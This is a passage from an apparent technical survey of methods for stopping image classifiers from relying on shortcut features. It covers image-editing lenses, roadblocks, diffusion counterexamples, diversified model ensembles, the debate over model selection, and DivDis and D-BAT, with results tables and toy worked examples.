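On ImageNet, joining the features added almost nothing except in the rotation task. Joining seems to matter more on Places205, but the gains there are hard to interpret because each is measured against a baseline of matching length. For the joined features, that baseline is two copies of the standard features. In the rotation task, it scored 39.2%, compared with 41.3% for a single copy. The joined features scored 40.6%, less than the 41.8% of the lens features alone. The table also doesn't fully separate the effect of removing features from that of recombining them, because most of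 the networks had also trained on the original pictures.

For SimCLR, the contrastive method from earlier sections, every setting of the lens lowered the ImageNet readout below its usual 68.9%. The lens mostly faded colours and blurred fine detail, which SimCLR's own random image changes already do. But the average score after fine-tuning rose from 48.8% to 51.5% on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks.

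### A lens for small shortcuts in labelled data

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary classification. They split it into two networks. One produces a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other paints a replacement picture R. The edited image is

x′ = A·R + (1 − A)·x

The classifier minimises its usual loss on x′, and the lens maximises that loss subject to the penalty

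λ [max(ρ, Ā) − ρ]

where Ā is the average of the mask. The lens can therefore repaint a share ρ of the image for free. At the 2.5% they used for CIFAR-10, this is about 26 of 1,024 pixels.

Training tended to oscillate. Once the lens had erased a shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, and the lens then stopped erasing it. To prevent this, Müller and colleagues also gave the classifier an unedited copy of each image. They planted shortcuts that revealed the class and tested on clean images, with these results:

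| Data | Planted shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour of a dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Location of a dot | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Text watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to the logo, but only about a third of the accuracy lost to the watermark across the whole image. The 95% interval around the logo score is nine points either way. The image weights of Dagaev and colleagues can't help when every image has the shortcut, so the results with dots show an advantage of editing.

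The best ρ for the location dot was roughly the share of the image the dot covered, and much larger values made the classifier worse on unedited images. Someone facing an unknown shortcut would not know this share. The clean test images also contained no misleading logos. Since the classifier had also trained on unedited copies, it might still follow a logo that pointed to the wrong bird.

### The roadblocks method

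A lens chases a classifier that keeps changing. Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, instead edit images against a classifier that has finished training. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier B on the original images in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Train an editing network G to minimise λ₁·MSE(B(G(x)), u) + λ₂·MSE(G(x), x). MSE is the mean squared error, and u gives each of the n classes the same score, 1/n.
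3. Train a new classifier E on the edited images by minimising MSE(E(G(x)), y), where y is the correct label. Alternate between this step and the previous one.
4. If needed, freeze E as well and repeat the process with edits that confuse both classifiers. Stop when a new classifier can no longer fit the training set. Two classifiers are usually enough.
5. Combine the classifiers.

As in the feature sieve, the goal is equal scores for all classes. But G is not trained on E's loss, so only the second term in step 2 protects the features that E needs.

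Niu and colleagues suggest merging the classifiers' features when the test conditions are unknown. Another option is to have the classifiers vote and treat strong disagreement as the mark of an unusual image. To avoid a suspected bias, they suggest keeping the model that fits the training set better, since a biased feature usually matches the labels less exactly. That rule can't be used to choose between the models on BAR, where the place matches the action in every training image.

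On BAR the method reached 69.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Standard training scored 49.9% and the best competing method 63.5%, but both figures come from an earlier paper, so different starting weights could explain some of the gap. On CelebA, where the task was to detect heavy makeup and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy on conflicting examples rose from 33.8% to 64.1%. On coloured digits with 1% conflicting examples, the method scored 82.0%, barely above the 81.7% of the best competitor that used no knowledge of the bias.

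These results give one score for the whole method, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the edits and how much from combining classifiers. However, Niu and colleagues report that making two models' internal features differ, without editing any images, rarely produced a new decision rule. They think this is because a network can represent the same feature in many ways.

The editing network repainted the colours of the digits and left their shapes intact, but on photographs it mostly added noise and blur, around the outline of the face in CelebA and in the surroundings in BAR. Faint pixel patterns easily confuse networks, so B may fail on an edited climbing picture where the rock wall is still plainly visible, and E could then learn to use the wall again. Heat maps suggest that E relied more on the climber and B more on the mountain, but Niu and colleagues chose which BAR examples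 to show.

### Why the size of a shortcut matters

The squared-change penalty is low for erasing small shortcuts. Suppose a picture measures 224 by 224 pixels and contains a 20 by 20 logo, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1. Changing every colour value in the logo by 0.5 adds 300 to the sum of squares. The same change over the whole picture adds about 37,600, or 125 times as much. If the lens changed every colour value in the picture equally, it could change each by less than 0.05 before the sum reached 300.

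So the penalty depends on the strength of the change as well as its area. The planted colour fringes covered the whole image, but the lens removed them because this took only a faint change. Removing a strong colour cast incurs a larger penalty, and Minderer and colleagues still had to standardise patch colours by hand in the patch-location task. The penalty in Müller and colleagues' method works similarly, since completely repainting a tenth of the picture incurs the same penalty as blending 10% of new content into every pixel.

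Lowering the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the lens can then also damage the object. A logo in the corner of a photo covers few of the pixels that show a bird. But an animal's fur texture occupies the same pixels as the animal, so an edit strong enough to destroy the texture is likely to damage other features that identify the animal. A background lies mostly outside the object, but replacing it requires an accurate outline and a new scene that doesn't reveal the label.

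Small features are not always spurious. In the rotation task, the lens altered dogs' eyes and noses even under the heaviest penalty, and altered their legs only when the penalty was lighter. Müller and colleagues assume that real features are usually more spread out than shortcuts. A small nodule in a lung scan would be an exception, and a lens might erase it.

### Looking at what the lens changed

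An edited image is easier to inspect than a change inside the network because a person can compare it with the original. Implicit feature modification shifts embeddings, so its developers had to look up the nearest real picture to guess what a shift meant. A lens edits the picture itself, so a person can see directly where it changed.

Minderer and colleagues compared the changes made by lenses trained on different tasks and data sets. The patch-location lens mainly changed colour fringes along sharp edges, while the jigsaw lens changed colours near the image borders. They also compared a lens trained on ImageNet with one trained on frames from YouTube videos. The six pictures that the ImageNet lens altered most, relative to the YouTube lens, all showed dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. The YouTube lens had a relatively stronger effect on pictures with strong horizontal and vertical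 edges, possibly because many videos have black bars.

A person can use such differences to decide whether the lens is erasing a watermark or the animal. But an edit that looks right doesn't prove that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut. Müller and colleagues trained on chest X-rays labelled as healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia, and their lens erased text and markers near the edges. Heat maps then showed the classifier relying more on the lungs, but the researchers had no test set free of shortcuts, so they could not measure whether accuracy improved. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray can reveal which hospital it came from, and erasing a few markers would not remove that information.

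### Having a teacher judge the edits

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, make this kind of inspection part of training. They start from a trained classifier and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then compares the two pictures. If the property being classified really has changed, the edited picture gets the new label. Otherwise it keeps the old one. They then retrain the classifier on both the originals and the edits.

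Suppose a classifier for smiles has learned to use a copyright tag. The editor changes the tag, and the classifier switches its answer. The teacher, who provides information missing from the training images, sees that the person is still smiling, so the edited picture keeps the label "smiling". It becomes a conflicting example, which the original data may not have contained.

The choice of editor also tests small and spread-out shortcuts. In the table, accuracy is the average over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so guessing gives 50%. The first task was to judge a square's brightness when the background's brightness was misleading. The second was to recognise a smile despite a copyright tag, and the third was to find cancer in tissue slides whose staining varied by hospital.

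| Editor | Background | Copyright tag | Hospital staining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |
| FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| SCE | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

ACE is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It worked on the small tag but had no effect on the two shortcuts that covered the image. SCE, a later editor built on ACE to produce more varied changes, worked on all three. But FastDiME did better on the background than on the tag, so whether an editor succeeds doesn't depend only on the shortcut's size.

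The teacher in these experiments was usually another classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation, and anyone who already had such a classifier could use it directly. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation. The human's judgements improved the classifier, though less than the artificial teacher's, while random judgements reduced its accuracy to chance. On the tissue slides, a competing method that received perfect labels for the shortcut did slightly better, at 81.3%.

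SCE's slowness is another obstacle. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured about 0.02 edits per second for SCE and 64 for their own editor. On the squares, their editor closed 82.6% of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 88.8% for SCE. For that result, it relied on an encoder trained to recover the exact four properties that generate the images, and such properties aren't available for real photographs.

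### Generated backgrounds and edited X-rays

When the user knows that the background is the problem, an image generator can replace it. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) cuts out the object with a segmentation model and uses the generator FLUX.1-Fill to paint four new backgrounds around it. It then trains an encoder contrastively, with two versions of the same object as the positive pair, so the original background no longer helps to match them. Finally, it trains a classifier with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the combination of object and background with the highest loss.

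On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for standard training. Without the contrastive stage it was 89.6%, so training the encoder to match the two versions added about three points. GroupDRO scored 91.6% without any generated images, so adding them as ordinary training data gave no clear benefit. The best competitor scored 92.4%, and the full method's lead over it is well within the variation between runs. Waterbirds is also a favourable case for replacing backgrounds because its birds were pasted onto them.

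The method's lead was larger on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs in a new setting. It reached 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the next best method, though the standard deviations were about two points. The method needs labels for the backgrounds as well as the objects.

Cutting out the object doesn't work for every shortcut. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, point out that a mask cannot capture changes in age or viewing angle, which affect the whole X-ray. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, edit chest X-rays from a text prompt instead of using masks, to correct classifiers that treat one disease as a sign of another. They add a single finding to a scan, such as fluid around the lungs, and train the classifier on real and edited scans together.

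Compared with a model trained only on real scans, AUC rose by 3–19% in internal tests. In external tests it rose by 1–11% for five of six findings. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited scans realistic, but the test included no real scans for comparison. Cooke and colleagues also warn that edits may contain changes too subtle for a reader to see.

The generator introduced correlations of its own. For most of the other conditions, 35–50% of the scans edited to show the condition also showed an enlarged heart, and for fluid in the lungs the figure was 92%. The retrained classifier also had a new tendency to underestimate the probability of a disease when another was present, because each edit was meant to add only one finding.

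## Collections of models trained to use different features

Erasing a feature from a network or from images requires guessing in advance which feature is unwanted. Teney and colleagues instead train dozens of classifiers on the same data, push each one to use something different, and choose between them after training. Some of the classifiers still use the simple feature, so it remains available if it turns out to be the right one.

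### The penalty on aligned gradients

The classifiers share a feature extractor f, such as a pretrained image network, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h = f(x). Each classifier gᵢ is a small network with two hidden layers that turns h into a score for every class. Its *input gradient* at h, written ∇gᵢ(h), lists how sensitive its highest score is to small changes in each number in h.

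Training minimises

Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ)·∇gⱼ(hₖ)

where R(gᵢ) is the usual classification loss of classifier i, the index k runs over the training examples, and λ is a weight. The first term makes every classifier fit the training labels. The second is the diversity penalty, which adds up the dot products of the input gradients for all pairs of classifiers. It is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same numbers in the same direction.

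Making the classifiers' weights different would be simpler but would not guarantee different behaviour, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing its outputs.

The classifiers are small and use the same batches of images, so training many of them takes little more compute than training one. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single laptop.

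### What a right angle between gradients does

The first section used inputs of the form (3y, y), where y is the label, +1 or −1. A linear classifier's gradient at every input is its weights, (w₁, w₂). Suppose every classifier must give a score of exactly y on the training data. Many classifiers do, because this only requires 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. The table shows three pairs of them, with each score multiplied by the label so that a positive value means a correct answer.

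| Pair of classifiers | Dot product of gradients | Training inputs (3y, y) | First feature reversed (−3y, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | −0.8 and −0.8 |
| (⅓, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.2) | 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and −1.4 |

Ordinary training tends to produce the first pair, two copies of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. In the second pair, the gradients are at right angles, so a step along the first classifier's gradient changes its score but not the second's. The classifiers in this pair agree on the training data but give opposite answers when the first feature reverses.

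Teney and colleagues make the same argument for curved functions with a first-order approximation. Near a training point hₖ, a classifier's score is roughly

g(h) ≈ g(hₖ) + (h − hₖ)·∇g(hₖ)

The classification loss makes the first term nearly equal for all the classifiers. The penalty makes the second term differ between them, so their scores differ more as h moves away from the training data.

The third pair in the table shows the limits of this argument. Its gradients are also at right angles and its scores differ, but both classifiers get the reversed input wrong because each one mixes the two features. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not cleanly separate spurious features from useful ones. They expect a large enough collection of models to separate them, but have no rule for how large it must be.

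They also found that the classifiers have to train at the same time. When they trained one after another, each new classifier differed only slightly from the last, for instance by using another pixel of the same digit. The toy example suggests another reason to train them together. If the first classifier stays fixed at (0.3, 0.1), its dot product with any classifier that fits the data is 0.1 × (3w₁ + w₂) = 0.1, so the penalty is the same for all of them.

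### Four-part collages

Teney and colleagues extended the digit-and-vehicle collages of Shah and colleagues to four parts. Each image has a handwritten zero or one (MNIST), a zero or one from a photographed house number (SVHN), a pullover or coat (Fashion-MNIST), and a car or truck (CIFAR-10). All four parts predict the label in training. In each of the four test sets, only one part still matches the label and the others are random, so a classifier that ignores that part scores about 50%.

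The classifiers worked directly on the pixels of shrunken greyscale images, without a feature extractor. To get an upper bound on how well such a small network could do, the team also trained it on images in which only one part was predictive. The table gives these upper bounds and the accuracy of the best model on each test set.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
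| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used the digit, although each started from different random weights. Models trained with dropout, which randomly blanks pixels, reached at most 54.9% accuracy on the other three parts, and those trained with three other standard penalties did no better than guessing.

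With the penalty, the 32 models included some that used each part. The best models went about 80% of the way from 50% to the upper bound on house numbers, 70% on clothing and 59% on vehicles. Each row combines several models, because a model that did well on one part was usually near chance on the rest. More models still used the digit or the clothing than the house number or the vehicle, which helps to explain why larger collections did better.

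Taking the best of 32 scores inflates the result only slightly here. Each test set has 10,240 images, so the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and the best of 32 such models would score around 51%. The 61.1% on vehicles is therefore a real but modest effect.

### Baseline, selection and method on photographs

The gains on photographs are much smaller. On BAR, the benchmark of actions in typical places, Nam and colleagues had reported 51.9% accuracy for standard training and 63.0% for Learning from Failure. Teney and colleagues first built a better baseline, a small classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, which reached 62.0% without any method for avoiding shortcuts. Nam and colleagues had used the smaller ResNet-18, so Learning from Failure might also have improved with the larger network.

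The other photographic test was PACS, which has seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth, and the table shows the average over the four choices of test style. Each collection has 64 models. *Oracle selection* means choosing the model with the highest score on the test set itself.

| | Average single model | All models combined | Best model (oracle selection) |
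|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, ordinary training | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR, penalty on gradient size | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| BAR, penalty on score size | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| BAR, diversity penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, ordinary training | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, diversity penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

Accuracy on BAR rose 15.2 points, from the published 51.9% to the final 67.1%. The better baseline accounts for 10.1 points, and picking the best of 64 ordinary models by test score adds another 2.9. That leaves 2.2 points for the diversity penalty, or about 14 of the 654 test images. Two older penalties that only keep gradients or scores small came within 0.1 points of the same result, a difference of less than one image. The diversity penalty has a clearer lead when all the models vote together, at 66.1% compared with 65.2% for the next best.

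That vote doesn't require choosing between models, and the average single model improved too. Teney and colleagues attribute both improvements to the BAR data set. They argue that ordinary training already finds the simplest solution, so any change leads to more complex ones, which happen to work better on BAR. They warn that this may not hold for other data. The scores also depend on the test set because the team used test accuracy to choose the weight of every penalty, having found no other reliable way to choose it.

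On PACS, the penalty raised the best model's score by 1.3 points and the average model's by 0.9. The baseline, at 82.0%, already beat five of the six published methods that Teney and colleagues list, and the sixth had 82.4%. However, they used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the shared ResNet-18, which may partly explain the baseline's high score.

Teney and colleagues also took the PACS model that scored highest on art paintings and used it, without retraining, to detect horses and people in a separate dataset, VLCS. It reached an AUC of 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary model and at most 76.3% for models with other penalties. This makes it less likely that the model's high PACS score was due to luck, and it is better evidence for the method than the small gain on PACS itself. However, the test covers only two classes, and the paper gives no spread for these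 figures.

### The dispute over selection

Someone who trains 64 models must choose one to use, and the oracle scores assume that they always choose the best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing a model. The paper is about *domain generalisation*, in which the training data come from several labelled sources, or domains, and the test data come from a new one.

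They compared standard training with eight specialised algorithms on seven data sets. Every algorithm used the same network architecture, the same image augmentations and a search over 20 random settings. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They selected models by accuracy on one of three sets: held-back images from the training domains, each training domain left out in turn, or the test domain (oracle selection).

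| Selection by | Standard training, seven data sets | Best other algorithm, seven data sets | Standard training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A left-out training domain | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat standard training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong baseline to a larger network, better augmentation and careful tuning, and add that these changes might also improve some specialised methods.

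Of the data sets, the coloured digits come closest to having a planted shortcut, because the link between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain, led standard training by almost 12 points under oracle selection. The lead disappeared when models were selected using only images from the training domains. The search had produced good models, but those images weren't enough to identify them.

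The study did not test the diversity penalty, so it does not show that the penalty's gains would vanish, but it does provide a baseline for judging their size. Standard training of a ResNet-50 reached 85.7% on PACS without using test images for model selection. This is higher than the 84.2% Teney and colleagues got with a ResNet-18 by choosing the best of 64 models on the test set. They say they lacked the computing resources for the larger network.

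Teney and colleagues respond that every method needs outside information to tell the intended feature from a shortcut, and that most need it for every training example. Their method needs it only after training, when a small labelled set or an expert's inspection can supply it. They treat learning and selection as separate problems, and report oracle scores as the highest that any selection rule could reach.

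They also argue that the comparison with published methods is fair, because methods that don't improve test set results are rarely published. By this argument, the whole field has been selecting on test data, and their paper differs only in doing so openly.

The argument about missing information is sound, and the IRM result supports it. The argument about fairness is weaker, because undisclosed selection by other researchers makes their scores less trustworthy too, but does not make an upper bound an expected result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle scores for unfinished methods if researchers label them clearly and limit access to the test domain. They allowed 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm, with no early stopping, and a collection of 64 models exceeds that limit even without tuning λ.

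How much outside information a user would need depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. With 100 labelled images from the new conditions, each BAR model's score would have a standard error of nearly five points, while the best model leads the average one by less than three. Scoring all the models on the same images would cancel some of this noise, but probably not enough. On the collages, a user with 100 images could easily identify a model that classifies by the house numbers, but would often miss the best vehicle model, because the best of 32 models guessing at random would also score about 60%. A user with several hundred labelled images could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the best approach for anyone who wants to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons.

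Inspection needs no labels and works well on the collages, where plotting the gradients shows which quarter of the image a model uses. It is harder on BAR and PACS because the shared extractor averages its features over the whole image before passing them to the classifiers, so the gradients correspond to the extractor's channels rather than locations in the image.

### Why ordinary validation accuracy can point the wrong way

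An easier rule would be to keep the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested this rule in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from five hospitals. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They then repeated the procedure with the diversity penalty, training 24 copies per run, which gave 24,000 more.

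Ordinary classifiers built on the same network tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital when they had slightly higher accuracy at the training hospitals. The diversified classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern clearer. As in-distribution accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy would therefore exclude the poor ones but miss those with the highest OOD accuracy.

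A model that relies on a spurious feature can be more accurate on data like its training data because that feature is often less ambiguous. A blue background may identify birds in the training photographs more reliably than their shape does, so a model that switches to shape loses some in-distribution accuracy.

The pattern is easy to overlook because it disappeared when the team kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks in one plot. The team also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further data sets, including Waterbirds, using common training methods without the diversity penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, by contrast, found that validation on the training domains worked better than leaving one domain out. Both results can be true, since a rule that is right on average over mild shifts may still fail on a data set with a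 strong shortcut.

### Fewer models, restricted to realistic changes

The penalty needs large collections partly because classifiers can satisfy it without using different features. For example, if the toy inputs had a third number that was always zero, in training and at test time, the classifiers (0.3, 0.1, 0.316) and (0.3, 0.1, −0.316) would have gradients at right angles but give identical answers on every input that can occur. This can happen in far more ways with photographs, because real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids.

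Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, add a term that closes this loophole. They first fit a model of what realistic images look like, using unlabelled images that ideally include the kind expected at test time. During training, they project each input gradient onto the directions in which realistic images vary and penalise the squared distance between the gradient and its projection. In the toy example, this would penalise any weight on the third number. They also replace the dot product, which keeps falling once the angle between gradients passes 90 degrees, with the squared cosine of that angle, which is smallest at 90 degrees.

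After this stage they switch off both penalties and fine-tune the models. Each model now receives only the pixels to which it was more sensitive than any other model, and they replace the rest with random values from other images. This keeps the models different without the penalties hindering their training.

On the four-part collages, eight models trained this way averaged 76.2% over the four test sets before fine-tuning, again taking the best model for each set. This is about the same as the 76.9% that 32 models averaged in the original paper. Fine-tuning raised the average to 84.8%, close to the upper bound of 85.5%. The largest gain was on clothing, from 61.1% to 81.4%.

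It is less clear how much the restriction to realistic directions adds. In the new paper, eight models with the original penalty average only 64.2%, but the 2021 paper reports 73.7% for the same number of models. The restriction gains 12 points over the first figure but only 2.5 over the second. Neither paper explains the difference. The collages also favour the method, because the unlabelled images included the test sets and so showed all four parts varying independently.

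On Camelyon17 the team trained 12 linear classifiers on frozen features and reported the best one at the test hospital:

| Training | Best model's accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|
| Standard | 68.4% |
| With the independence penalty | 74.6% |
| Also restricted to realistic directions | 81.6% |
| With fine-tuning and combination of models | 82.5% |

Because the features were frozen, the pretrained network must already have contained information that its original classifier did not use. The absolute scores depended heavily on which pretrained network the team used.

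In the same experiment, the outside information had to come from the test hospital itself. Camelyon17 has a validation hospital that, like the test hospital, is absent from the training data, but the model that did best there was usually not the one that did best at the test hospital. A small sample from the test hospital was enough, since accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the full test set.

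The gains were smaller on the yes-or-no questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The accuracy of the best of 16 models rose from 67.3% to 71.5% on test questions with unusual answers, and from 68.6% to 69.3% on the ordinary validation questions. Three models could give the same answer about whether a man was wearing glasses while relying on different regions of the picture, so agreement between models on familiar data is poor evidence that they use the same feature.

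### OrthoP: projecting out what the first network used

Morwani and colleagues train their networks one after another and replace the penalty with a hard constraint. Their method, OrthoP, builds on the finding that networks with one hidden layer, which they trained on 2,048 features from a pretrained ResNet-50, give answers that depend almost entirely on a few directions in the feature space.

On Waterbirds, three directions were enough to determine most of the network's labels. When mixed inputs combined these three components from one image with everything else from another, the network labelled them according to the first image with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% on unmixed inputs. This is evidence of simplicity bias on photographs, obtained without anyone having to name the features beforehand.

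OrthoP then works as follows:

1. Train a network and find the main directions in its first layer of weights.
2. Remove these directions from every input by projecting onto the space at right angles to them.
3. Train a second network on what remains.
4. Average the scores of the two networks.

Morwani and colleagues prove that the two networks use different features if the features are independent within each class and only one of them separates the classes with a straight boundary. The first network then uses that feature and the second uses the others. The toy data does not meet the second condition, because both features have straight boundaries. Every input also lies on the line through (3, 1), which is the direction an ordinary classifier learns, so projecting out that direction would leave nothing for the second network to use.

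On real features, the second network differed somewhat from the first, but the two still shared most of their mistakes even after the projection. *Mistake diversity* is the share of errors made by the network with fewer errors that the other network does not make. On Waterbirds it was 2.9% for two independently trained networks and 14.5% with OrthoP. On a two-class set of photographs it rose from 3.9% to 21.2%.

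The evidence for robustness comes from tests in which the researchers added Gaussian noise to the ResNet features instead of the images. As the noise increased, the OrthoP pair kept its accuracy better than a pair of independently trained networks. Random noise disturbs all features alike, but a shortcut fails because one particular feature becomes misleading. The first network would then be confidently wrong, and averaging its scores with the second network's would help only if the second were more confident.

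### Steering a single network

*Predicting is not Understanding* and OrthoP both keep several models. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) instead trains one network at a time and changes its activation function, which is the simple nonlinear step between layers. On collages of a digit and a vehicle, fully connected networks with the standard function, ReLU, tended to use the shortcut. Learned functions could steer a network towards either part of the image.

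They conclude that simplicity bias is not an inevitable result of training by gradient descent, although the learned functions did not avoid shortcuts completely. They simulated out-of-distribution conditions to learn the functions, so information about the intended feature is used before the final network is trained, whereas in the collections of Teney and colleagues it is used afterwards, when somebody chooses a model.

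## Models trained to disagree on unlabelled data

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that has learned the animals and one that has learned the ground give the same answers on all the training pictures but different answers on a cow in the desert. This difference can be detected even if the desert picture has no label. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce DivDis, which trains models to give different answers on unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. The gradient penalty in the previous section compares models only on the training pictures and works best with dozens of models, whereas DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, usually train two.

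### Two penalties

DivDis trains one network with a shared body and several output layers, called *heads*. Every head has to classify the labelled images correctly. On the unlabelled images, the answers of one head should give no information about the answers of another. Training minimises

Σᵢ R(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

where R(fᵢ) is the usual classification loss of head i. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images,

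I(fᵢ; fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the average probability that head i predicts a while head j predicts b, and pᵢ(a) is the average probability that head i predicts a. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to a preset mix p, usually the mix in the training labels. Without it, a head could reduce the mutual information to zero by predicting the same label for every unlabelled image.

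Vasudeva and colleagues penalised mutual information, as DivDis does, but only among examples with the same label. DivDis applies its penalty to unlabelled images, so it penalises two heads for agreeing even when both are right.

D-BAT comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. They train one model in the standard way, then a second, separate model that minimises its classification loss plus α times the average over the unlabelled images of

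A(x) = −log [ p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the models would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A(x) is therefore small when they confidently disagree. Training the models one after the other keeps the simplest rule in the collection, in case it is the right one.

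### Four unlabelled examples

In this example, colour and shape are each 0 or 1. In training, both equal the label, and the first model has learned to predict the label from colour. The table covers the four possible unlabelled examples and three candidates for the second model. Every model gives its answer a probability of 0.9.

| Colour, shape | First model | Second model copies colour | Second model uses shape | Second model reverses colour |
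|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement with first model | | none | half | all |
| Mutual information (DivDis) | | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Average A(x) (D-BAT) | | 1.715 | 0.957 | 0.198 |

The DivDis penalty is lowest for the model that uses shape, which disagrees with the first model on half the examples. The D-BAT penalty is lowest for the model that reverses colour, which disagrees on all of them. However, reversing colour gives wrong answers on the training data, which raises the classification loss. At this level of confidence, D-BAT's total loss is lower for the shape model if α is below about 2.9 and lower for the colour-reversing model if α is higher.

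Without the examples (0, 0) and (1, 1), colour and shape always conflict. A model that uses shape then disagrees with the first model on every remaining example, so it gets D-BAT's lowest penalty and still fits the training data equally well. DivDis now penalises this model as much as a copy of the first, because its answers are exactly the reverse of the first model's. No confident rule based only on colour and shape satisfies both DivDis penalties here, so the second head has to be unsure or use something else in the picture.

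The developers of the two methods disagree about which penalty is right. Lee and colleagues argue that a model that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong measure, and show that minimising it selects a mixture of the two features when the features conflict on every unlabelled point. They present this as a flaw in Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional example, but Lee and colleagues describe unlabelled points that cover all four combinations of the features, and on those points minimising mutual information selects the intended rule.

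### Results for DivDis

Lee and colleagues removed every example in which the shortcut conflicted with the class from the training sets of three benchmarks, to make the task as ambiguous as possible. The unlabelled data still contained such examples. In the CelebA task, lipstick predicts whether a celebrity's mouth is open. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" predict that one sentence contradicts another. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of class and shortcut.

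| Data | Guessing | Standard training | Best of two reweighting methods | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

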